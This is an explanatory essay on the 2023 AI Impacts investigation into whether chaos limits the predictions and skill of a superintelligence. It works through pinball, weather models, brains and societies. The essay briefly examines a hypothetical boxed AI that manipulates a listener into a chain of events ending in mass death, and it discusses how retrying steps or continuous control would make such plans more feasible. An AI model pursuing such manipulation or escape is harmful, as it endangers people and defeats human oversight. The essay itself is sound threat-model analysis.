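# Chaos and intrinsic unpredictability as limits on AI forecasting: the AI Impacts investigation by Jeffrey Heninger

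## The 2023 investigation and how chaos limits prediction

Chaos theory is the study of systems that follow fixed rules but cannot be forecast far ahead, because small differences in their starting state grow exponentially. Histories of the subject, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), usually begin in 1963, when the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this behaviour in a simple model of a convecting fluid. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson used the theory to ask whether some things are impossible for any mind to predict, however intelligent. Heninger was a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence.

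They published one report, two wiki pages and three blog posts between February and April 2023. The report, *Chaos and Intrinsic Unpredictability*, is background reading on what chaos is, and the wiki pages cite it on which predictions survive chaos and what it means to control a chaotic system. One blog post, *Whole Bird Emulation Requires Quantum Mechanics*, is about how birds navigate. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), posted on 29 March, gives a worked example, and *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), posted on 7 April, introduces the whole investigation. Both wiki pages are dated 31 March. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) goes through arguments about AI that might need revising, and *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) collects evidence on people and their brains.

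### The argument

Heninger and Johnson were arguing against a view that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could do the necessary calculations. To it, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". If the world is that predictable, more intelligence should always bring better forecasts and plans, and a mind far above ours should outdo us at nearly everything. Heninger and Johnson think that people who discuss advanced AI often assume this without stating it when they suppose that there is "ample headroom" above humans, meaning a large gap between human skill at a task and the best skill that is physically possible.

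In an extreme version, which Heninger knew only from conversation, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events, too intricate for any human to follow, that ends in factories that kill everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to be astonishingly good at prediction.

Headroom can be small for two quite different reasons. Tic-tac-toe is so easy that a child can play it perfectly. Other tasks are so hard that nobody, human or machine, can do them well, and AI Impacts offers pinball as the example, with chess as a game in which humans turned out to be far from the best possible play. The investigation concerns tasks like pinball. It defines a superintelligence very generously, as a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey physical law, since whatever limits such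 a mind also limits every weaker one. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In a chaotic system, any error in what a forecaster knows about the starting state grows exponentially.
2. There is always some error. Instruments have finite precision, theories hold only where someone has tested them, computers round their numbers, and outside forces intrude.
3. Intelligence can shrink part of this error but not all of it, because thermal and quantum effects leave a remainder that no amount of thought removes.
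4. After a finite time the remainder has therefore grown as large as the thing the forecaster wants to know.
5. Some of the systems that people care about are chaotic in this way.
6. So there are predictions about those systems on which even a superintelligence meets a low ceiling.

This kind of unpredictability is called intrinsic because no amount of intelligence or computing power can remove it when the necessary information cannot be obtained. The exponential growth of errors is a mathematical result, and few people would dispute that measurements are imperfect. Evidence is needed to show that brains, markets or the weather are chaotic, and that the resulting ceiling on prediction is low. Saying that some predictions have a ceiling is also a much weaker claim than saying that AI has little room to outperform humans in general. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not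 omniscience* objected that it conflates the two. The commenter argued that an AI able to do the work of ten trillion unusually able people at a hundred times human speed would not be omniscient, but would still have plenty of headroom.

### Errors, Lyapunov times and horizons

Chaos is hard to define exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several definitions, lists counterexamples, and reports no consensus among mathematicians and scientists. The working definition most common among scientists, and the one that matters for forecasting, is that a chaotic system follows fixed rules and small differences in its starting state grow exponentially.

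Exponential error growth alone does not make a system unpredictable. If a number is repeatedly multiplied by 1.1, an error in the first number grows exponentially, but so does the number, so the percentage error stays the same. In a typical chaotic system, by contrast, the motion stays within bounds. Neighbouring paths stretch apart and then fold back among one another, so a growing error ends up as large as the whole region in which the system moves.

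The average rate of growth is the Lyapunov exponent, written λ. An error that starts at size δ₀ reaches about δ₀e^(λt) after a time t. A forecaster who can live with an error of size Δ has a useful forecast until the one equals the other, which gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

or, in words, one over the growth rate, times the logarithm of the tolerated error divided by the initial error. This T is the prediction horizon, the distance into the future at which the forecast stops being useful. The Lyapunov time is the time in which the error grows by some fixed factor. Physicists often take the factor e, which makes it 1/λ. AI Impacts quotes it "per bit", meaning the time in which the uncertainty doubles, or about 0.69/λ. Each doubling costs the forecaster one binary digit of what they knew at the start.

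Better measurement extends the prediction horizon only logarithmically. Halving the initial error adds one doubling time, no matter how good the measurement already was. A tenfold improvement adds 3.3 doubling times, and so does the next tenfold improvement, which will probably cost far more. Nine significant digits, the precision that Heninger and Johnson cite for the magnetic moment of the electron, add about thirty doubling times. To double the horizon, someone who knows the state to one part in a thousand has to know it to one part in a million. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive the same formula in *Predictability*, a long review, and observe that the horizon depends so weakly on the two errors that the exponent basically determines it.

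Real horizons can be longer than the formula gives, because it assumes that the error stays very small, whereas in many systems large errors grow more slowly than tiny ones. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the constant λ with a rate that depends on the size of the error, which should give longer prediction times. Growth is also uneven, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an error that is multiplied in turn by 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2. The error doubles per step on average but shrinks at the third step, and a forecaster who knows where such steps fall can do better than the average growth rate implies.

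### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Pinball is a standard example for teaching chaos. ChaosBook's *Overture*, the opening chapter of a graduate textbook that Heninger and Johnson recommend, uses a pinball game to illustrate most of the book's concepts. Heninger keeps only three round disks of radius R, arranged in a triangle near the top of the table with a gap of at least L between any two. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball loses no speed, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

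Suppose the ball comes towards a disk along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance b. It strikes the surface at an angle θ from head-on, where

b = R sin θ.

Now compare a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It hits the disk at a slightly different angle, and differentiating the equation shows how different: db = R cos θ dθ. A ball that strikes at θ leaves along a line at 2θ to the one it came in on, so the two balls, which arrived in parallel, leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. They then travel at least L before they meet the next disk, and by that time they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives

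new error ≥ 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

since cos θ is never more than 1. Every bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, and N bounces multiply it by at least (2L/R) to the power N.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by 5. Suppose two balls start 10⁻¹⁰ m apart, roughly the diameter of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply that gap by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball now strikes a disk dead centre, the other misses it. At one metre per second, and with the shortest possible flights, the twelve bounces take 0.6 seconds. A LessWrong reviewer of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* accepted this core calculation, given its assumptions, but firmly rejected Heninger's conclusions about control.

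A launcher a thousand times more precise would add ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces. The same arithmetic covers the whole range from a careless launch to the smallest length that physicists discuss:

| Error at launch | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹³ m | 16 |
| 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 22 |
| 10⁻³⁵ m (the Planck length) | 48 |

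Controlling the launch to within a Planck length instead of the width of an atom makes it ten million billion billion times more precise, but makes only 36 more bounces predictable. Billiard balls are even harder to predict because they travel further between collisions. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) estimates that a Planck-length error grows into complete uncertainty about a ball's direction after 16 collisions.

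### What the uncertainty principle allows

Heninger says the atom-sized error is a limit that no technology can overcome, which his argument requires. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, an object's momentum becomes less definite as its position becomes more definite. He argues that placing the ball more precisely would therefore make its velocity uncertain enough to spoil the forecast after a similar number of bounces.

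This is wrong for a pinball, which the uncertainty principle allows to be placed far more precisely than the width of an atom. The principle sets a minimum for the uncertainty in position times the uncertainty in momentum, and momentum is mass times velocity. An electron confined to the width of an atom has a velocity uncertain by hundreds of kilometres per second. A standard 80-gram pinball placed with the same precision has a velocity uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second, which over a 5 cm gap displaces it by less than a billionth of a billionth of a millimetre.

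How much room follows from a formula that Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, worked out for colliding billiard balls. If a is the uncertainty in position, the matching uncertainty in velocity adds a further ħl/(2mva) by the time the ball has covered a distance l at speed v, where m is its mass and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Making a smaller makes the second term larger. The sum is smallest at

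a = √(ħl / 2mv).

For m = 0.08 kg, v = 1 m/s and l = 5 cm, this gives an initial error of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ m, about 17 million times smaller than an atom. If the error grows by a factor of 5 per bounce, it reaches the radius of a disk after about 22 bounces. Counting both terms of the sum doubles the initial error, which shortens this by less than half a bounce.

The estimate assumes perfectly round, perfectly still disks and a point-sized ball, and the growth factor is rough. Heninger's factor of 5 is a lower bound that leaves out the existing distance between the two paths and the angle between them from earlier bounces. Albrecht and Phillips include the distance, which would make the factor 6 and the limit 20 bounces. Including the angle too gives a factor of nearly 7 and a limit of about 19 for a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks. A real pinball is 27 mm wide and would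 have much less free space between the disks, which lowers the factor to about 3 and raises the limit above 30.

The 12-bounce limit therefore depends on how precisely the ball is launched. Heninger guesses that a superintelligence with sharper cameras and better machining might start to beat humans after about 8 bounces, so it has a good deal more to gain if the limit is 22 bounces rather than 12. But his general argument still holds, because a launch 17 million times more precise than he thought possible adds only ten bounces, or half a second of play.

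Doing the whole calculation in quantum mechanics, which Heninger discusses in an appendix, does not help either. The ball's wave function begins as a compact packet that follows the classical path and widens at the classical Lyapunov rate. Once the packet is as wide as the disks, it soon spreads over the whole table, and the theory then gives only the probability of finding the ball at each place.

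In practice, heat limits prediction long before quantum mechanics does. At room temperature, a ball jitters as a whole at around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second, enough to shift it by a tenth of an atom's width before it reaches the first disk. With an error of that size, its path can be predicted for about 13 bounces, which happens to be close to Heninger's figure. This limit is less strict than the quantum one, because an ingenious player could chill the table or measure the drift.

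### Predicting the path and predicting the statistics

When the forecast of the path has failed, the ball could be nearly anywhere, but much remains predictable about a thousand such balls, including what share are still among the disks after five bounces and how often a ball hits the left disk rather than the right. Weather forecasters use the same distinction between individual paths and statistics when they fall back on historical averages, or when they run a model from many slightly different starting points and report rain in 30 percent of the runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable.

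Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaos, and they think a superintelligence could be better at such statistics than we are. Where the statistics are reliable, a forecaster can also coarse-grain, replacing the fine detail with a simpler model at a larger scale. Engineers do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual molecules. Heninger and Johnson then describe two kinds of chaos in which this fallback also fails.

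In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. If the three disks also drifted chaotically around the table, the share of balls that survive five bounces would change from week to week, and last week's record would be a poor guide to next week's share.

In multistable chaos, the system has several long-run patterns of behaviour, and the starting state decides which one it settles into. For example, a ball on a table with two clusters of disks, one tight and one loose, ends up in one or the other. Lecture slides from the Santa Fe Institute (2018) add that a nonlinear system can have any number of such patterns, and that there is no way to know in advance how many there are or where they lie. Heninger and Johnson write that the statistics of multistable systems also can't be predicted reliably. This seems too strong, because a ball launched squarely at the tight cluster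 will behave like a ball in that cluster. Prediction is harder when the system starts near the boundary between two patterns, or when a small disturbance can knock it across. Even then, some regularities survive, such as the way a turbulent fluid spreads its energy over large and small eddies, and a superintelligence might find others that people have missed.

### Noise, and patterns that people destroy

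Chaos can occur in a fully deterministic system. Two pinballs launched from *exactly* the same state would follow the same path forever, and the unpredictability comes entirely from not knowing that state exactly. Thermal noise is the jostling of molecules too numerous to track. AI Impacts argues that even a superintelligence could not track them if it has to obey the second law of thermodynamics, since detailed knowledge of their motion would let it sort fast molecules from slow ones and create a temperature difference without doing work. On the usual interpretation of quantum theory, even a complete description of the present gives only probabilities for what a measurement will find. Heninger and Johnson argue that thermal and quantum noise supply the first small error and chaos enlarges it. Without chaos, the noise would mostly average out, as it does in a computer chip, whose bits stay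 at 0 or 1 despite the motion of their atoms.

Albrecht and Phillips doubt that thermal noise is a source of uncertainty separate from quantum effects. When they apply their billiard formula to the molecules of air and water, quantum uncertainty dominates within a single collision, and they conclude that every practical use of probability rests on amplified quantum fluctuations. If they are right, the irreducible uncertainty in the argument is present in everyday surroundings, not just in laboratories. Their claim about all probability is harder to establish, and they call their treatment of a coin toss a plausibility argument.

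Prediction may also have hard limits even when measurements are perfect. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes physicists searching ordinary physical systems for the kind of unanswerable question long known in mathematics and computer science.

Financial markets are unpredictable for another reason. AI Impacts notes that some researchers have reported chaos in market data, but thinks it better to regard markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that once people find a pattern in prices, they trade on it until it disappears. A pinball table, by contrast, does not change when someone learns to predict the ball. Because a market's unpredictability depends on how clever the other traders are, a superintelligence could use patterns they cannot see, until its own trades removed them.

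## Which physical and social systems are chaotic

Heninger could calculate how fast errors grow in pinball because he chose a table simple enough to analyze with school geometry. Researchers have two main ways to look for chaos in messier systems. They can run a good model twice from nearly identical starting points and see whether the runs separate, or they can test recordings of the system itself. Meteorologists have excellent models and use the first method. Neuroscientists mostly depend on recordings, which are harder to interpret. Neither method works well for whole societies.

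### Weather

AI Impacts says it is impossible to predict the weather more than 10 days ahead, except statistically. Today's good forecasts do stop being useful at around that point, but most estimates of the limit itself are longer. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar figure of two weeks to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found errors doubling every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. One scientist quoted in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* saw no reason for the limit to be a fixed number, since it should vary with the region, altitude and scale of the weather.

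In ordinary chaos, such as that of Lorenz's 1963 model, a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere has a finite forecast horizon that no reduction in the initial error can extend. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that this is because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days, errors in its individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still.

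Suppose that a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and predicts storm systems seven days ahead. Boxes half the size capture smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the total approaches

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

The factor of one half is an illustration, but any constant factor below one gives a finite total. If Lorenz was right, a superintelligence with almost perfect instruments would face the same limit on how far ahead it could forecast as a good weather service. When Palmer wrote, nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow have this property.

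The main support comes from simulations. For *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran a conventional model, which solves the physical equations, from five starting states that differed by only a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. Earlier simulations had shown that such tiny errors grow first in storm clouds, where they scramble the cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours, and then spread to larger and larger scales until they reach the planet's biggest weather patterns after about two weeks.

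Selz and Craig repeated the runs with ten sizes of initial error. Each equal percentage cut in the error lengthened the forecast by about the same amount, as in ordinary chaos, until the error was about a tenth of the present uncertainty. Below that the gains shrank, and the forecast horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The figure depends on how much error a forecaster will tolerate, and every run began on the same day in June 2021. Today's errors are still large enough that better measurements would lengthen forecasts. Sidik (2023), in *AI meets its match*, likewise says that measurement errors are still so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters in practice.

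### AI weather models and the 30-day result

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations, and they now match or beat conventional models on many measures. But they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that tiny errors grew far too slowly in one such model, Pangu-Weather, which would wrongly suggest that weather is predictable without limit. In their 2026 test of six models, some, including Pangu-Weather, showed no limit. Others, such as GraphCast, did show one, at roughly 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but only because numerical noise had swamped the tiny differences between the starting states. In two of the models, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig switched from graphics processors to ordinary ones.

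*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training data. These are snapshots taken hours apart on a coarse grid, so they leave out fast, small motions. The team trained twelve networks on a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Training on the complete data produced something like the butterfly effect, but made the forecasts about seven times worse.

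Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour time steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grow almost as fast as in a physical model. Some of the lost forecast range may come from taking 24 times as many imperfect steps. Still, the toy atmosphere suggests that an AI model can forecast well partly because it has learned a smoother version of the world, so its forecasts are doubtful evidence of how predictable the real world is.

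Vonich and Hakim drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked whether *any* starting state would lead GraphCast to the weather that followed. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the recorded weather, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this over longer and longer periods. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases fitted over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful, by the field's usual standard, for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim suggest that large-scale weather is at least this predictable, and that errors in small motions may affect it only weakly.

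Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method requires data on the weather being forecast. Finding such a starting state by measurement would also be extremely hard. The difference between two neighbouring GraphCast runs doubles about once a day, so by the formula for ordinary chaos, going from 10 useful days to 27.5 takes a starting state roughly 180,000 times more accurate. The adjusted states were also partly tailored to GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

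Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakened the result further. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. This cut the error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent from adjusting the starting state. If adjusting the model works about as well as adjusting the starting state, a close fit is poor evidence that the adjusted starting state is nearer the truth. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast cut the error by 87 percent, but that may only mean that a flexible enough model can be fitted to any particular stretch of weather. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the 30-day result shows a longer intrinsic limit.

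Both camps could be partly right. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the two-week limit applies to the full state of the atmosphere, while slow features such as planet-sized waves remain predictable for longer. The estimates measure different things. The middle four rows of the table below come from earlier work that Vonich and Hakim review.

| What the estimate measures | Days ahead |
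|---|---|
| Conventional model with almost no initial error (Selz and Craig) | 12–13 |
| Mid-latitude forecasts if initial errors fell tenfold | about 15 |
| Storm-resolving models with almost no initial error, mid-latitudes | 17 |
| The same, tropics | more than 20 |
| Averages over many forecasts | about 23 |
| GraphCast with starting states fitted afterwards (Vonich and Hakim) | 27.5 |

AI Impacts was therefore wrong to call all weather forecasting beyond 10 days impossible, but this barely weakens the wider argument, because the atmosphere is chaotic according to all these accounts and a month is still a short horizon for anyone planning years ahead. It is still unclear whether ever better measurements would keep slowly extending the range of forecasts or eventually stop extending it.

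### Chaos too slow to notice

The Earth's mantle also moves chaotically, but over such long periods that no human plan depends on it. In *On the predictability limit of convection models of the Earth's mantle*, Bello, Coltice and colleagues (2014) ran pairs of simulations from slightly different starts. In their most Earth-like case, errors took 136 million years to grow by a factor of e, or 94 million years to double. Since geologists know the present state of the mantle to within about 5 percent, Bello and colleagues put the prediction horizon at 95 million years.

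Earthquakes are hard to predict for reasons other than chaos. AI Impacts points out that conditions inside a fault are hard to measure, and that rock breaks far faster than the mantle flows. In ecology, food webs with many species are probably chaotic, but a population that fluctuates wildly may only be responding to chaotic weather.

### Neurons and brains

In the brain, the relevant timescales range from milliseconds to seconds. Most of the experiments AI Impacts describes come from a 2003 review by the neuroscientists Henri Korn and Philippe Faure, and many are older than the review.

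Single neurons can certainly behave chaotically. The standard equations for a nerve fibre, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived from the squid's giant axon in 1952, produce steady, periodic or chaotic firing depending on the conditions. Experiments on the axon show similar behaviour, although some used electrical or chemical stimulation that would not occur in a living squid. Recordings from other animals vary in quality. One from a sea slug neuron showed signs of chaos, but it was short and its statistics drifted.

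The clearest case of chaos in a small network of neurons comes from the inferior olive, a cluster of rhythmically firing cells in the brainstem. In guinea pigs, these cells became chaotic through their connections, as two pendulums do when one hangs from the other. About three variables were enough to describe their activity, which makes chaos much easier to distinguish from noise. Uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, even knowing the state to nine significant digits would not help predict it a third of a second later.

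The retina shows how a nervous system can pass from order into chaos. Experimenters flashed a light at salamander and human eyes and recorded the response:

| Flashes per second | Response of the retina |
|---|---|
| Below 9 | The same after every flash |
| 9 to 12 | Repeats every second flash |
| 12 to 15 | Repeats every fourth flash |
| Above 15 | Chaotic |

Repeated doubling of this kind is a classic route to chaos, so seeing the doublings occur in order is better evidence of chaos than an irregular recording alone. But the experiment used a strobe light, and the retina may behave quite differently in ordinary vision.

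The most suggestive example of useful chaos is in the rabbit's olfactory bulb, which processes smells. The bulb's activity looked chaotic at rest, but settled into a regular rhythm when the rabbit sniffed a smell it had learned. Each learned smell had its own rhythm. AI Impacts suggests that the bulb stores memories as rhythms hidden within the chaos, which the right smell can bring out. The recordings date from the mid-1980s, and the interpretation depends on telling chaos from noise, which researchers later found difficult when studying whole brains.

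An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the summed activity of millions of neurons through the skull. Some researchers reported chaos in normal EEGs, while others showed that certain kinds of random noise produce similar recordings. Researchers often check a test for chaos by repeating it on a scrambled copy of the recording, which keeps the mix of frequencies but loses any finer structure. If the scrambled copy also looks chaotic, the original result is not evidence of chaos. When Walter Pritchard and colleagues did this with resting EEGs in 1995, they found structure that simple noise could not explain, but no sign of chaos with only a few variables. Chaos with very many variables remains possible, but it is nearly impossible to distinguish from noise in a recording of realistic length.

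Epileptic seizures are a better case for chaos. The brain's activity becomes much simpler during a seizure, and AI Impacts reports that it is then clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. It also cites a 1991 finding that the measured Lyapunov exponent starts to fall minutes before a seizure, which could give patients a warning. This finding has not held up well. *Inability of Lyapunov Exponents to Predict Epileptic Seizures* (Lai et al., 2003) showed that noise and short recordings can hide the changes needed for such a warning. These problems also make the older estimates of how fast uncertainty grows less reliable.

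AI Impacts concludes that brain activity can be inherently unpredictable within a second, but this conflates the doubling time with the prediction horizon. At the rate measured in seizures, an error of one part in a thousand takes ten doublings, or 3 to 5 seconds, to become as large as the signal. At the rate in the guinea pig cells, the same growth takes less than a tenth of a second. No one has measured a single figure for the whole brain, and there may not be one.

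### From atoms to behaviour

Fast chaos in some neurons makes a person unpredictable only if the unavoidable small uncertainties in the motion of molecules grow large enough to affect choices and actions. The brain could prevent this at any level where it averages over smaller-scale details, as a computer chip does. The eye seems to do something similar with very faint light. A single photon can trigger a receptor cell, but AI Impacts notes that the retina does not seem to signal the brain until it has detected nearly ten.

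AI Impacts finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at nearly every scale, and admits that this makes it hard to establish an unbroken chain from atoms to behaviour. It thinks such a chain is likely in "at least some important sub-system of the brain in some circumstances", and says that people would be impossible to control if the chain were complete. By the end of the page, however, it drops this condition and states that completely predicting or controlling a human brain is not possible.

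Michael London and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, estimated that one extra spike from a single neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. A disturbance that small can therefore spread quickly, and the random opening and closing of molecular channels in a neuron's membrane can determine whether it fires when it is close to its threshold. But London and colleagues also concluded that a cortex this noisy probably can't rely on the exact timing of spikes and must mostly use average firing rates. Using averages would shield behaviour from the noise.

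AI Impacts' conclusion depends on the word "completely". The evidence makes it very likely that nobody could predict every spike in a human brain for more than a moment, but it doesn't show that nobody could predict what the person will say or do. Molecular noise might well tip a person who is evenly torn between two options, but it almost certainly would not change whether someone answers to their own name. Nobody knows how many human decisions are that evenly balanced, and none of these experiments measured it. The claim about control is weaker still, because it depends on the complete chain and also assumes that correcting a disturbance requires intervening at the scale where it began.

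### Societies

AI Impacts claims little expertise on societies and tries only to show that some chaos exists above the level of the individual. Its best example is dense traffic, which engineers model as a fluid. Both the models and some measurements suggest that the flow can vary chaotically as well as bunch into stop-and-go waves. Road designers try to prevent this, so a road with chaotic traffic may not stay that way. The evidence for chaos in financial markets is poor because they involve so many variables that chaos looks much like noise.

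AI Impacts restates the question about history as whether a single person can have a lasting effect, and leaves it to historians. Part of it can be answered without them. In June 1944 the Allies postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of the weather. When events depend on the weather like this, they are at least as unpredictable as the weather, whether or not human affairs are chaotic in themselves. Historians dispute whether such differences keep growing or whether larger forces, such as economics and population, bring events back to a similar course. Meteorologists can settle the equivalent question by running a model twice from slightly different starting conditions. Nobody can rerun history, and it seldom returns to a similar state, so nobody can measure how fast two nearly identical societies would diverge.

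*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) provides a good measurement of how well people can predict individual lives. It reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of variables collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. The teams could use any method, including machine learning. The best predictions explained about 20 percent of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and only about 5 percent for the other four outcomes, such as eviction. They were barely better than a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert.

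Poor prediction has many possible causes besides chaos. The survey may have missed important factors or measured them badly. Four thousand families may be too few to learn from, and six years leave plenty of time for chance events. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and traced the failures to a mixture of such causes, some of which more data could reduce. Chaos would mean, more specifically, that the lives of two children in almost identical circumstances diverge at an exponential rate. The data can't test this because, with thousands of variables and only a few thousand families, no two children are nearly similar enough.

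## Whether a limit on prediction limits what a superintelligence can do

Heninger introduced his pinball calculation as a demonstration that chaos limits the *skill* of any intelligence as well as its ability to forecast. The step from forecasting to skill depends on his premise that if you can't predict what will happen, "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform ..." Critics of the post mostly accepted the physics and disputed this premise.

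The premise is most plausible for plans made entirely in advance. AI Impacts argues that skill at many tasks depends on knowing what each available choice would lead to. In a chaotic system, each small improvement in that knowledge takes more effort than the last, so Heninger and Johnson conclude that such systems offer "diminishing returns to intelligence". How quickly the returns diminish would affect how dangerous an AI slightly smarter than people would be.

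The idea that a limit on prediction limits what a superintelligence can do is strongest for the story of a boxed AI that destroys the world by changing someone's tone of voice. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous, because the chain of events will meet a chaotic system somewhere and the next step will become unpredictable. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working. The whole plan has a 12 percent chance. But if the planner can notice a failed step and retry it once, each step has a 99 percent chance and the whole plan has an 82 percent chance. The boxed AI's plan fails largely because the AI speaks once and can't adjust anything afterwards.

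### Avoiding the chaos

Heninger describes how professional pinball players avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. He thinks this makes for a boring game, and guesses that some ramps release extra balls because the designers wanted to bring the chaos back.

His critics thought this refuted the premise. Players can't predict a ball bouncing among the disks, but they perform consistently well, and one critic said the best can go for days without losing a ball. AI Impacts acknowledges on its own wiki page that a machine could beat humans at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic areas. So even if the 12-bounce limit were exactly right, it wouldn't limit the score.

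The essayist Gwern Branwen goes further in *Hacking Pinball High Scores*, which lists dozens of ways to convince someone that you have a high score, including hiring a professional, moving the ball with magnets, bribing the machine's owner and doctoring a photograph. Many of these tricks depend on fooling people, who may be harder to predict than the ball, and a failed bribe can have worse consequences than a lost game. Still, Heninger considered only one route to the goal, and an argument that chaos puts a goal out of reach has to cover every route.

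Engineers can avoid unpredictability in a similar way. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023) argues that the real world, unlike chess, demands slow trial and error. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could search a huge range of designs for one that works even if some measurements are off, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. This is a good reply where such designs exist and the designer knows enough to recognise them, but finding out whether both are true may take experiments. Understanding AI also argues that most of the work comes after the idea, and that people won't help unless they understand what the work is for.

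AI Impacts also suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce the chaos around it, because plans are easier to make in a predictable world. Planned forests and cities are usually simpler than unplanned ones. If this is right, today's unpredictability is a poor guide to how much an AI would face once it could rearrange the world.

### Steering a chaotic system

Chaos is sometimes unavoidable, but a controller who can keep measuring a chaotic system may be able to steer it. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on early computer weather forecasts, is supposed to have said that we would predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones.

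In the three-disk example, each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's predicted path by 5. If a camera can locate the path to within 0.1 mm and nobody touches the ball, the error grows to 0.5 mm, then 2.5 mm, then 12.5 mm. On the fourth bounce it reaches 62.5 mm, well past the 20 mm radius of a disk.

A magnet under the table can keep the ball on course. After the first bounce, the ball is up to 0.5 mm off course, and the magnet pushes it back. The camera measures the ball's position with an error of 0.1 mm, so the correction leaves an error of that size, which grows to 0.5 mm by the next bounce. The magnet then corrects it again. The error stays near 0.5 mm whether the game lasts ten bounces or a million. The controller still has to predict the ball's motion, but only one bounce ahead.

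The magnet can correct the ball's path less often, but each correction must then be larger. The last column below shows the sideways speed the magnet must give a ball travelling at one metre per second to bring it back on course within the 5 cm before the next disk.

| Time between corrections | Largest error | Sideways speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bounce | 0.5 mm | 1 cm/s |
| 2 bounces | 2.5 mm | 5 cm/s |
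| 3 bounces | 12.5 mm | 25 cm/s |
| 4 bounces | 62.5 mm | Too late |

A controller that acts only on every third bounce needs either a push 25 times as strong or a camera 25 times as precise, which would keep the error at half a millimetre. Speed, precision and force are therefore partly interchangeable, as one of Heninger's critics pointed out. Fusion reactors rely mostly on speed. Their control systems hold an unstable plasma in place by adjusting the magnetic field very rapidly, without forecasting far ahead what the plasma would do by itself.

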